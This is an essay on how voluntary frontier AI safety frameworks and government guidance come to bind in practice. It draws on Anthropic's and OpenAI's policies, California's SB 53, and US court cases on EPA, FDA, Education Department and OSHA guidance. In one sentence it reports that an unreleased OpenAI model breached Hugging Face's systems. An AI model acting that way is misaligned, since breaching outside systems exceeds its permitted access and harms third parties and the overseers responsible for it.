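# When Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Start Acting Like Binding Rules

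## Safety frameworks, government guidance and what makes a rule binding

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. The first framework appeared in September 2023, when no law required one. Governments also publish guidance, codes and agreements on AI that they call voluntary. Both are usually called soft law, meaning norms that are not legally binding in form but that their authors want people to follow, and that people often do.

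A voluntary document can still be risky to ignore. In June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for federal review. Companies that decline face no legal penalty, as Liu points out in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026). But in the same month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of the public release. The department used export controls and cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit. Export controls and the review program rest on separate legal powers, but a company deciding whether to submit its next model knows that the same government recently ordered a model suspended.

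A company's own safety framework can also become binding. Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary, but California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The label "voluntary" alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer can choose not to comply.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

The AI-risk researcher Holden Karnofsky described the general form of these documents as "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that part of their appeal was that companies could make them without first agreeing that the danger was near.

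The "if" is a capability threshold, and the "then" is a set of safeguards. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) concerns models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model has that ability. The safeguards for this threshold include filters on dangerous material, rules on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

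A framework also needs someone to decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what it means for release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final word. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers already create.

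OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can override. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

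*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, counts twelve developers that had published one by September 2026. The number has hardly changed, since the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Some important developers are missing. Of the nine companies in its index, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, all Chinese, and it urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

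*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores reflect what companies had written, not what they did, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The paper's findings on wording are more useful for judging whether the frameworks are binding. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most serious steps, such as pausing development, and left it unclear who could make the final decision. Such commitments are hard to enforce because they are so hard to break.

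### Company documents and government documents

The law treats a company's framework and a government's guidance differently because of who wrote them, although the two can look much alike and even share headings.

A company can write or change its own policy without anyone's permission. Under the current terms of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board can amend the policy after consulting the trustees, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Administrative law does not restrict such changes because it governs public authorities. An outsider who wants to enforce the policy needs another legal basis, such as a contract, a law against deceiving consumers or investors, or a statute written for the purpose.

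California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a statute of that last kind, and companies have responded by addressing their legal duties in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as the framework that California law requires. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also covers its regulatory duties in separate documents. This is a sensible way to keep a safety policy flexible, but it may leave a company's most ambitious promises in the document with the least legal force.

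A government body has only the powers that the law gives it, and it normally has to follow a set procedure to impose a duty. It can issue guidance without following that procedure, on the understanding that the guidance creates no duty. When governments act together on AI, they normally use soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies the G7's code for advanced-model developers and the declarations of the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi as non-binding.

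Soft law matters a good deal inside countries too. About half the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) had no binding AI instrument of their own. The study counts a "should" as enforceable soft law if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, and as non-enforceable if it doesn't. That distinction seems right, because a recommendation from a regulator that can open an investigation carries more weight than the same recommendation from an advisory council.

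### Degrees of hardness

Scholars have never agreed on where to draw the line between hard and soft law, as Guzman and Meyer noted in *International Soft Law* (2010), so it is more workable to treat hardness as a matter of degree. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as combining three properties, one or more of which are weaker in softer law. Obligation is how firmly the text commits those it addresses, precision is how exactly it specifies what they must do, and delegation is how far the parties have handed interpretation, dispute settlement and enforcement to somebody else. The three can vary independently. Abbott and Snidal were writing about international arrangements, but their scheme works just as well for an AI company and a state legislature.

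The obligation in Anthropic's policy is low overall, though uneven. The company calls the document "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". It firmly commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, but its safety goals are "not hard commitments", and it declines to commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the whole industry. Precision is mixed. One threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, which someone could at least try to measure. Elsewhere the standard is a "strong argument" for safety, and reasonable people will disagree about what counts as strong. Delegation is low. The company's own officer interprets the policy. An outside party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, without judging the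 outcomes, and outside reviewers of risk reports can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

SB 53 scores high on obligation because a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish its framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary. The statute's precision is mixed. It is exact about whom it covers. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), from another law firm, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute is much less exact about what counts as a breach, since it relies on each company to describe its own approach, and Stelling and colleagues call the meaning of a violation legally unclear. Delegation is high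 because the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The two documents differ most in obligation and delegation. They differ little in precision, and the company's text is more exact on some points. This helps explain why legislators find it attractive to borrow from frameworks, because the company supplies the technical content and the statute adds the legal duty and the enforcer.

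### Rules and guidance in American law

US federal agencies issue both legislative rules, which have the force of law, and guidance, which is not supposed to bind anyone. Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion. An outsider can easily confuse the two.

Suppose a statute requires restaurants to have clean kitchens. If the agency adopts a legislative rule that staff must wash the walls every week, a restaurant that misses a week has broken the law, even if its kitchen is spotless. If the agency instead issues guidance that weekly washing will usually be enough, the restaurant may clean in some other way. The agency must then listen to the restaurant's explanation, and it must show that the kitchen was dirty before imposing a fine.

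Because a legislative rule can create new duties, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to go through notice and comment before issuing one. The agency publishes its proposal, anyone may send comments, and the agency must consider them and explain its final choice. Courts expect it to answer the significant objections. The process can take a year or several years. The Act exempts guidance from this process so that an agency can tell people what it thinks the law means without a long delay. The Act applies only to agencies, not to companies, and the Supreme Court has held that it does not apply to the president.

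The exemption gives an agency that wants quick obedience a reason to write its demand as guidance. A US court will usually hear a challenge only to "final agency action", meaning a decision that the agency has completed and that has legal consequences. The agency can reply that its guidance has no such consequences. If the court agrees, an objector may have to disobey, wait for the agency to bring a case, and raise the objection as a defendant with penalties at stake, so many firms would rather comply.

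Courts have decided whether agency guidance is binding by looking at its practical effect. They ask whether the agency treats the document as binding or leaves people no real choice but to obey, whatever the wording. A disclaimer on the first page saying the document isn't binding is evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. Nearly every statement by a regulator puts some pressure on people to comply, so courts have had to decide how much pressure makes a document binding.

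### Four ways a voluntary document comes to bind

The simplest way for a guidance document to become binding in practice is for an agency to enforce it as if it were law. Inspectors may cite departures from it as violations, or officials may reject applications that do not match it. By doing this routinely, the agency gives the document the effect of a rule it could have adopted openly through notice and comment.

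In other cases nobody enforces the document, but an organization that refuses to follow it loses something else, such as a contract, a license or friendly inspections. Liu traces how this happened with the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary advice. In 2016 officials reorganized the yearly security audits of federal agencies around it. A year later the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were putting it into practice, and the budget office could flag or cut the technology budgets of those that did badly. The framework then spread to private suppliers through government contracts. It generally remains voluntary for privately owned critical infrastructure.

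Liu contrasts this with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that the Obama administration issued in 2012. The government was not Facebook's customer and did not fund Google's computers, so it could not use contracts or funding to pressure them. It needed legislation, but no member of Congress sponsored its 2015 draft bill. Two cases are limited evidence, and privacy was the more divisive subject. But the comparison suggests checking what else a government controls before treating its requests as voluntary.

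A statute can also adopt a document that began as voluntary. SB 53 does this directly by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish. A less strict method is a safe harbor, which treats those who follow a stated standard as compliant or gives them a defense. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah offer organizations a defense against data-breach lawsuits if their security programs follow a recognized standard such as NIST's. Organizations there can still ignore the standard, but a cautious lawyer would be unlikely to recommend it.

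Finally, a court may hold an agency or a company to a document it wrote. The central idea is reliance, meaning that someone acted on the assumption that the author would honor a statement and was harmed when the author did not. Estoppel stops a party from going back on a statement that another party reasonably relied on. In English and related law, the doctrine of legitimate expectation can hold a public body to a clear promise or settled practice. Investors who bought shares in reliance on a company's safety claims may have a case under securities law. For an AI company's framework, which the company wrote to govern itself, this route matters most where no statute has made the framework binding.

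### Forms of accountability

A document may be binding and still leave the people it affects with no way to complain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens that helps show this. Under this definition, others must be able to observe what an actor does, the actor must be required to justify it to a competent body, and that body must be able to impose consequences.

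Few legal mechanisms supply all of this at once. Public comment lets people argue with an agency, but only before it adopts a rule, and only if it uses that procedure. People have no equivalent right to comment on a company's framework. Disclosure supplies information, and a careful reader can learn a lot from Anthropic's risk reports, but she cannot make the company act on what she learns.

In judicial review, a court examines whether a government agency had the power to make a decision, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons. A successful challenger can have the decision set aside but cannot recover money under the Administrative Procedure Act, even if obeying an unlawful document was very expensive. Penalties punish a wrongdoer and go to the state, so they depend on an official's willingness to bring a case. Damages go to the person who suffered the loss, who can sue without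 waiting for an official but must prove the loss, its cause and often reliance. Damages are therefore almost useless to someone who fears a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

Rost rated six arrangements for overseeing AI. Medical-device regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration rated strongly on accountability because it makes evidence public, has advisory committees that question it, and can withdraw a product. Rost describes frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, but the contrast between these two arrangements seems hard to dispute.

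### The case for soft law and the case against it

The best argument for soft law in AI is that too little is yet known to write detailed binding rules. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will suffice. A legislature would know less, and its guesses would be harder to undo. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

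Soft law lets those with the most expertise write a first version quickly and correct it as they learn. In August 2026, OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework after it judged that Astra might have reached a critical level and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Congress moves more slowly. Liu cites the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025 and which had not reached a floor vote by September 2026. Soft law can also become binding. Company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research center on AI governance.

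The case against treating soft law as binding is that it is quick to make largely because nobody has to publish a draft, answer objections or defend the result in court, and those steps protect other people. If firms then cannot refuse a regulator's guidance, they carry the burden of a law they never had the chance to object to. The public may not have had a say either, and a bargain between officials and a handful of companies can suit both while leaving everyone else worse protected.

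A company that can easily revise its framework can also easily weaken its commitments. Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's stated reason is that a pause by one careful company might only hand the lead to careless ones. That may well be true, but a company can give this kind of reason whenever a promise becomes hard to keep, so outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that can be weakened or dropped because of it.

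The objections about lack of consent and lack of review concern soft law that binds too much, and they come mostly from the firms under pressure. People who wanted protection object instead to easy retreat, which is a problem when soft law binds too little. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. If courts strike down guidance whenever it has real force, agencies may learn to write guidance that has none. Companies may also promise less if courts hold them strictly to their safety promises.

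## The EPA monitoring guidance that a court treated as a rule

In September 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a 19-page document on how power plants and factories should monitor their air pollution. EPA called the document guidance, skipped notice and comment, and put a disclaimer at the end. Electric power companies and trade associations for the chemical and petroleum industries sued. In April 2000 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, set the whole document aside. Courts still cite Judge Randolph's (2000) opinion in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* when an agency insists that its guidance is not binding.

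### What EPA asked of state permit officials

In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require operating permits for stationary sources of air pollution, such as power plants. States issue the permits under programs that EPA has approved. EPA has 45 days to object to a proposed permit, and the state may not issue it over EPA's objection. If a state refuses to take part, it can lose federal highway money and EPA can take over its permitting. State officials therefore have good reason to pay attention to what EPA wants.

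A permit brings together the emission limits and testing requirements that a plant already has to meet under state and federal standards. Some of those standards came with no testing requirement, so a 1992 EPA rule required states to add periodic monitoring to the permit if a standard "does not require periodic testing" or other monitoring. The companies took this to mean that a state had to add monitoring only if a standard had no test or just a single test at startup. If the standard already required a test every year, they thought the state only had to copy that requirement into the permit.

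EPA took a much broader view in the 1998 guidance. It directed state officials to review existing federal and state standards and to add monitoring to permits wherever they found the existing testing inadequate. EPA exempted a few categories, such as federal standards issued after November 1990, which it presumed to be adequate.

The companies told the court that one test of the gases leaving a smokestack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a day or more. If a standard required one test a year, a state official could decide under the guidance that this was too little and require one a month. Randolph thought nobody could seriously deny that this would be a substantive change. EPA had also promised in 1992 to use rulemaking to amend any federal standard that had too little monitoring, but it was now leaving that job to state officials, one permit at a time.

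### How the court decided that the guidance was binding

EPA's main defense was that the guidance was not binding, so the court should not review it. In a narrow sense EPA was right, since it had not used the procedure that gives a rule the force of law. But if courts accepted this argument, any agency could escape review by skipping that procedure, which is what the challengers accused EPA of doing. The court therefore asked whether the guidance was binding in practice, and considered its wording, the agency's conduct and the position of those it affected.

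Randolph compared the guidance's wording to a ukase, a decree of the Russian tsar: "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." EPA gave states no choice about reviewing their standards or adding monitoring where they found too little.

The exception was the last paragraph, where EPA wrote that the policies were "intended solely as guidance" and "cannot be relied upon to create any rights enforceable by any party". Randolph gave this almost no weight. EPA had been attaching the same language to its guidance documents since 1991, and he quoted the law professor Peter Strauss, who had called it "a charade". He also pointed out that the disclaimer was about rights, whereas the companies were complaining about obligations. The second answer seems to me more telling, because an agency can sincerely mean that nobody may enforce its guidance against it and still expect everyone to obey.

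Randolph listed several signs in an agency's conduct that a document is binding "for all practical purposes": officials in the field treat it as controlling, the agency bases enforcement on it, or the agency leads states and companies to believe that it will reject any permit that departs from the document. EPA had conceded that its position on the central issue was settled, and the court concluded that EPA's field officials were bound to apply that position.

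That left the states and companies with little choice. Every state except perhaps Florida and Texas had followed the guidance, and a company could not keep operating without a permit. Companies negotiating permits reported that state officials were relying on the guidance to insist on instruments that continuously measure the thickness of smoke with a beam of light, although the standard only required a trained observer to look at the plume. EPA did not dispute this account.

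There was otherwise little evidence of what had happened in practice. Neither side identified an emission standard that a state would have to change, and Randolph complained that the case came to the court "in pure abstraction". The court seems to have relied mainly on the guidance's wording, EPA's concession and the agency's power to block permits.

Even though the guidance was binding, the court still had to decide whether the 1992 rule already required what EPA was now demanding. An agency may explain firmly what an existing rule means without notice and comment, as long as the duty was already in the rule. The court held that this duty was not. A yearly test is "periodic" in the ordinary sense, so a standard that already included one left no gap for the rule to fill. EPA had in effect amended its own rule, which required the Clean Air Act's rulemaking procedure. The companies had challenged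 only parts of the guidance, but the court set all of it aside because the parts were too intertwined to separate.

### Where the practical-effect test came from

The idea that courts should look at practical effect was already 25 years old. In the early 1970s the United States was short of natural gas, and pipeline companies had to decide which customers to cut off first. In 1973 the Federal Power Commission, which regulated them, issued a policy statement without notice and comment. The Commission said it preferred to rank customers by how they used the gas, even where their contracts promised them more. Electricity generators were among the customers ranked low, and several customers challenged the statement in court.

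The challengers lost. According to MacKinnon (1974), in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission*, the critical difference between a rule and a policy statement is their practical effect in the agency's later proceedings. Once an agency has adopted a rule, a company can argue that the rule does not fit its situation, but it generally can't dispute whether the policy is sound. If the agency has only issued a policy statement, the company can challenge the policy itself, and the agency must defend it "just as if the policy statement had never been issued". The commission had said that it would hear such challenges, and it still had to approve each pipeline's plan separately, so the court accepted its assurance.

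The opinion also contrasts the gas policy with radio regulations that the Supreme Court considered in 1942. The broadcasting regulator had announced that it would refuse licenses to stations with certain kinds of network contract. Stations canceled or failed to renew their contracts with CBS before the regulator had brought a case against any of them. The regulator likened its regulations to a press release, but the Supreme Court let CBS sue at once. An agency can do serious damage just by announcing what it will do, if the people it regulates cannot risk testing whether it will follow through.

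*Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) was about corn contaminated with aflatoxins, which are produced by some molds and cause cancer in laboratory animals. In 1969 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set an "action level" for aflatoxins of 20 parts per billion in all foods. It chose the number partly because of what its equipment could detect, according to the FDA's *Action Levels for Aflatoxins in Animal Feeds*. A producer that sold corn above an action level could face enforcement, according to Quimbee's summary of the case.

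The FDA had set the level without notice and comment. It argued that action levels were nonbinding statements of enforcement policy. The institute replied that they restricted the agency's discretion so much that they amounted to legislative rules. The D.C. Circuit sided with the institute in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Non-Legislative Rules*. The FDA had described the levels in mandatory language, and it expected producers to obtain an exemption before exceeding them, which implied that the levels were binding.

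Judge Kenneth Starr dissented on this point because the FDA would still have to prove in court that the corn was adulterated, whatever the action level. In his 1985 opinion in an earlier round of the dispute, Starr noted that the FDA granted occasional exemptions and let producers blend contaminated corn with clean corn for animal feed.

Public interest groups, not producers, brought the corn case. Companies usually bring these cases because they think an agency is coercing them, but the practical-effect test can also help consumers arguing for a lower limit.

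Between 1974 and 2000, the courts broadened what they meant by practical effect. MacKinnon was mainly concerned with whether the agency would keep an open mind in later proceedings. In the monitoring case, the court also considered how states and companies had reacted. The broader meaning reflects how pressure works in practice, but it is harder to apply because people may go along with an agency for many reasons.

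### When agency action is final

A challenger also has to show that the agency's action is final. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final when the agency has completed its decision and the action has legal consequences.

*Bennett* itself involved a formally advisory document. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had given another agency its opinion on how an irrigation project in Oregon and California would affect endangered fish. The other agency was technically free to disregard the opinion, but its staff would have risked penalties if they did so and harmed the fish. The Court held that the opinion was final and that ranchers who stood to lose water could challenge it.

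An order can be binding without being final. Randolph's example is a temporary restraining order, which people must obey even though it decides nothing permanently. An agency can also make a final decision that requires nothing of anyone, such as refusing a request to write a new rule.

EPA circulated one draft four years before it issued the guidance and another in May 1998. It called the second a "Draft Final" guidance, then dropped the word "final" from the title of the published version, but this did not persuade the court. EPA also argued that it could still revise the guidance. Judge Randolph replied that all laws are subject to change and that even the Constitution can be amended. The same facts that showed the guidance was binding also showed that it had legal consequences.

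The same evidence often settles whether a document is final and whether it is a legislative rule, so judges tend to discuss the two questions together. But an agency's interpretation of an existing rule can be final, and so open to challenge, without requiring public comment.

### The mining guidance that survived

In 2014 the same court reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. Surface coal mining makes nearby streams saltier and therefore better at conducting electricity, and studies had linked high conductivity to harm to aquatic life. In 2011 EPA issued guidance recommending that conductivity in Appalachian streams not exceed 300 to 500 microsiemens per centimeter. As with air pollution, states issued the permits and EPA could object to them. West Virginia, Kentucky, coal companies and trade associations argued that applicants had no real choice but to comply.

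The trial judge ruled against EPA, based partly on evidence of what happened after the guidance came out, according to an abstract on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit reversed in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). Judge Brett Kavanaugh held that the guidance was not final and that the court could not yet review it.

At the hearing, EPA's lawyer conceded that the guidance had "no legal impact" and that state officials were "free to ignore it". EPA could not bring an enforcement case for violating the guidance or use it to defend refusing a permit. EPA had said nearly the opposite in the earlier case, where it agreed that its position was settled.

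The mining guidance also differed in its text. EPA had put caveats throughout the document, not just in the final paragraph, and the court found no relevant commands in it. Because the disclaimers were consistent with the rest of the document, the court this time counted them as evidence that the guidance was not binding. The court also looked for signs that EPA had applied the guidance as if it were binding, but found too little in what it called a sparse record.

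Kavanaugh considered the document's actual legal effect on those the agency regulates the most important of these factors. He accepted that companies might feel pressure to comply because "the writing is on the wall", but EPA had not ordered them to do anything. His approach is stricter than Randolph's, and I doubt that the two opinions are fully consistent. In both cases, a state that ignored EPA risked an objection to its next permit. An AI company deciding whether to submit an unreleased model for federal review faces much the same kind of pressure.

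The court told the mining companies that they could sue later if they were refused a permit. That is a real remedy, but a company can use it only after designing a mine, applying for a permit and being turned down. In the air pollution case, Randolph had noted that a challenge to an individual permit would not come before his court at all, which made waiting less attractive.

### The Education Department's letter

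The same body of law applied when the US Department of Education sent a "Dear Colleague" letter on February 14, 2025, to schools and universities that receive federal money. The letter explained how the department read Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs, after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on race in college admissions. It gave dropping a standardized test to increase racial diversity as an example of unlawful conduct, and it criticized diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. The department would begin enforcement within 14 days, and institutions that did not comply could lose federal funding. The letter came with a statement that it did not have the force of law.

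The department then published a long set of questions and answers and opened an online portal for complaints. In March it announced 51 investigations, citing the letter. In April it told state education agencies that they and their school districts had ten days to certify compliance, a deadline it later extended. At least 25 states signed the certification.

Teachers' and sociologists' organizations and an Oregon school district sued. On August 14, 2025, Judge Stephanie Gallagher of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled in *American Federation of Teachers v. Department of Education* that both the letter and the certification requirement were final agency actions and legislative rules. She vacated them, canceling their legal effect.

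She relied on Randolph's opinion to discount the disclaimer, and on a later D.C. Circuit case under which guidance is binding if it looks binding on its face or if the agency applies it as binding. She found that the letter met both tests. Its text went beyond existing law, since neither Title VI nor the 2023 decision had ever been read to stop schools from teaching about concepts relating to race, and the 51 investigations showed that the department was applying the letter as binding.

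The department's lawyers had also undermined their own case in a parallel New Hampshire lawsuit, where they agreed to pause any action based on the letter but kept the right to act under Title VI in general. That distinction made no sense if the letter only restated Title VI. On notice and comment, the department pointed to a footnote that listed addresses for sending comments. Gallagher held that inviting people to email an agency after it has decided is no substitute for notice and comment.

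The certification requirement was an easier case because it had no disclaimer and schools had to sign to keep their funding. Gallagher also found that both documents violated the Constitution, in part because they were too vague for teachers to know what they could say. These violations were grounds for vacating the documents even without the practical-effect test.

On April 24, 2025, a New Hampshire court blocked enforcement of both the letter and the certification, while a court in Washington blocked the certification but refused to block the letter. A court can refuse such a preliminary order without finding that a document is lawful, but the split at least suggests that the letter was harder to challenge than the certification.

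The government appealed the Maryland ruling in October 2025 and dropped the appeal in January 2026, before the parties had finished their written arguments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *American Federation of Teachers v. U.S. Department of Education*. The other suits ended soon afterward. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that the government agreed not to enforce its restrictions in New Hampshire, and the NAACP settled the Washington case, according to the Legal Defense Fund's *Black Students and Parents Reach Victory in Challenge* (2026).

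Gallagher's ruling remained in effect after the department dropped its appeal, as National Law Review's *US Department of Education Voluntarily Dismisses Appeal in DEI Guidance Litigation* (2026) confirmed in April. In June the two sides settled a dispute over the plaintiffs' legal fees. In their *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), they asked the court to vacate the March 2026 fee award, but not the ruling against the letter. But because no appeals court ruled on the merits, other judges are free to disagree with Gallagher's reasoning.

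### Whether the tests are workable

Judges have long complained about the line between rules and policy statements. In 1974 Judge MacKinnon repeated a professor's description of it as a "fuzzy product". Forty years later Judge Kavanaugh called the inquiry "quite difficult and confused". He thought everyone should be able to tell at once which kind of document they were reading. He also quoted the law professor John Manning, who considers sorting valid from invalid guidance one of the most troublesome problems in administrative law.

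Whether guidance counts as a binding rule can depend on what happens after it is published. An official can control the wording of a guidance document but may have little control over whether a regional office treats it as fixed two years later. A company that receives the document on the first day can't know whether that will happen. In the mining case, the court admitted that it would often get only an "early snapshot" of how an agency uses new guidance.

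Courts could instead ask only whether the agency can rely on the document as law in a later proceeding, which was roughly Starr's approach to the corn case. That test would be more predictable, but it would give the least protection when the pressure to comply is greatest, because if everyone obeys, there may never be a later proceeding. Randolph drew his broader test partly from the law professor Robert Anthony, who argued in 1992 that agencies should not use guidance to bind the public.

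Requiring notice and comment can make rulemaking slow and expensive. Randolph quoted another law professor, Richard Pierce, on how agencies can make their "real rules" through guidance "quickly and inexpensively". Randolph used the remark as a warning, but Pierce's article was about making rulemaking itself less cumbersome. Randolph also mentioned one federal rule that took sixty rounds of notice and comment. An agency that faces a process like that may prefer to publish nothing.

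The main reply to calls for stricter tests is that if courts treat every clear statement as a rule, agencies may keep their views to themselves or pass them on by telephone. Companies would then face the same preferences with no document to read or challenge. MacKinnon gave an early version of this argument. The gas regulator had no duty to publish its policy. Without the statement, it would have judged each pipeline's plan under what he called a "secret policy", and pipelines and their customers would have found it harder to plan.

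I find this persuasive for an agency that really decides case by case, but much less so for the 1998 monitoring guidance. EPA wanted officials across the country to change how they wrote permits, and it could hardly have done that in secret. It is also hard to measure how often fear of litigation stops agencies from writing guidance, since nobody can count the documents that officials decided not to write.

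Agencies can also respond by writing more cautiously. EPA's 2011 mining guidance reads as if the agency's lawyers had studied the 2000 opinion. It includes caveats throughout and replaces orders with recommendations. This softer approach had a drawback for EPA, because its lawyer had to tell a court that states could ignore the guidance. A state official who wanted to approve a mine above the recommended conductivity could then quote EPA's own lawyer. Still, the cautious wording could be seen cynically as a better disguise for the same pressure.

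## The OSHA program that was voluntary but costly to refuse

The companies in the EPA cases needed permits, so an agency that could block a permit had little need to threaten them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that inspects workplaces for hazards, had no permit to withhold. In 1997 it invited thousands of employers to join a safety program. It promised that joining would make an inspection much less likely, while employers that declined were certain to be inspected. Business groups sued, and in April 1999 the D.C. Circuit struck the program down in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor*.

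### What OSHA offered

OSHA used to pick dangerous industries and inspect employers within them at random, without knowing each workplace's safety record. To better target its inspections, it surveyed roughly 80,000 workplaces about their injuries in 1996. It then used the results to set up the Cooperative Compliance Program (OSHA, 1997).

OSHA put a workplace on its primary inspection list if it had at least seven injuries or illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers that led to lost or restricted workdays. The national average was 3.6. About 12,000 workplaces met the threshold, or 12,500 by the court's count. OSHA planned to inspect about 500 of the worst whatever they did. It let some 11,500 others choose whether to join the program and expected 8,000 to 10,000 to do so, according to Business Insurance's *OSHA compliance plan criticized by employers* (1997).

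If an employer refused to join, OSHA would carry out a comprehensive inspection before the end of 1999. If the employer joined, its chance of inspection fell to at most 30%, or at most 10% if it was small and also brought in state safety consultants. The court described this as a reduction of 70% to 90%. Participants' actual odds may have been even lower, since OSHA expected that many of its offices would not finish the inspections on their lists.

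In return, the employer had to meet eight requirements. The most important was to run a comprehensive safety and health program based on voluntary guidelines that OSHA had issued in 1989. The employer had to inspect its own workplace regularly, investigate near misses and let workers complain without fear of reprisal. It also had to deal with specific problems such as confined spaces and bloodborne diseases. OSHA wrote that an effective program "looks beyond specific requirements of law to address all hazards". Participants were also supposed to follow industry practices and their suppliers' safety recommendations.

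OSHA had some evidence that this approach worked. In Maine, the injury rate fell by about 30% among the first hundred companies to complete an earlier version. But OSHA had selected the Maine companies because they had unusually many compensation claims, and such high numbers tend to fall after a bad year anyway. The figure also left out companies that had not finished. Public comment would have let critics raise these points before OSHA expanded the program to most of the country.

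### OSHA's defense

In its invitation letter, OSHA told employers that they were "under no requirement or obligation" to join and could leave at any time. An employer that left would go back on the primary list. In court, OSHA argued that the program could not be a binding rule because employers faced no legal penalty for staying out. It also argued that the business groups had no right to sue, because employers who faced no penalty had suffered no injury.

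OSHA also argued that an inspection plan was merely procedural. An agency with limited staff has to decide where to send its inspectors. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies change their own procedures without notice and comment, which is sensible because OSHA would find it hard to respond to new information about dangerous workplaces if it had to consult the public every time it reordered its inspections.

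### Why the program needed public comment

Before reaching that question, the court had to decide whether the case belonged in a trial court. Challenges to an OSHA "standard", a rule meant to correct hazards, go straight to an appeals court, while challenges to OSHA's other rules start in a trial court. OSHA said that because employers could refuse the program, it was not a standard.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg looked instead at the program's practical effect, as Judge Randolph would a year later with EPA's monitoring guidance. The business groups argued that an inspection could be as burdensome as a fine, and OSHA did not deny it. A comprehensive inspection could last several weeks and take employees away from their work. Ginsburg took one of OSHA's stated objectives, "to leverage limited OSHA resources", to mean that the agency was deliberately using its power to inspect as leverage over employers.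 He wrote that the program's voluntary form was "but a veil for the threat it obscures". The burden of an inspection also gave employers an injury to sue over.

Ginsburg admitted that the program did not perfectly fit the definition of a standard, since it addressed hazards in general. Judge Laurence Silberman dissented on that point and would have sent the business groups to a trial court. But he agreed with the majority on the merits, so no judge on the panel accepted OSHA's reasons for skipping public comment.

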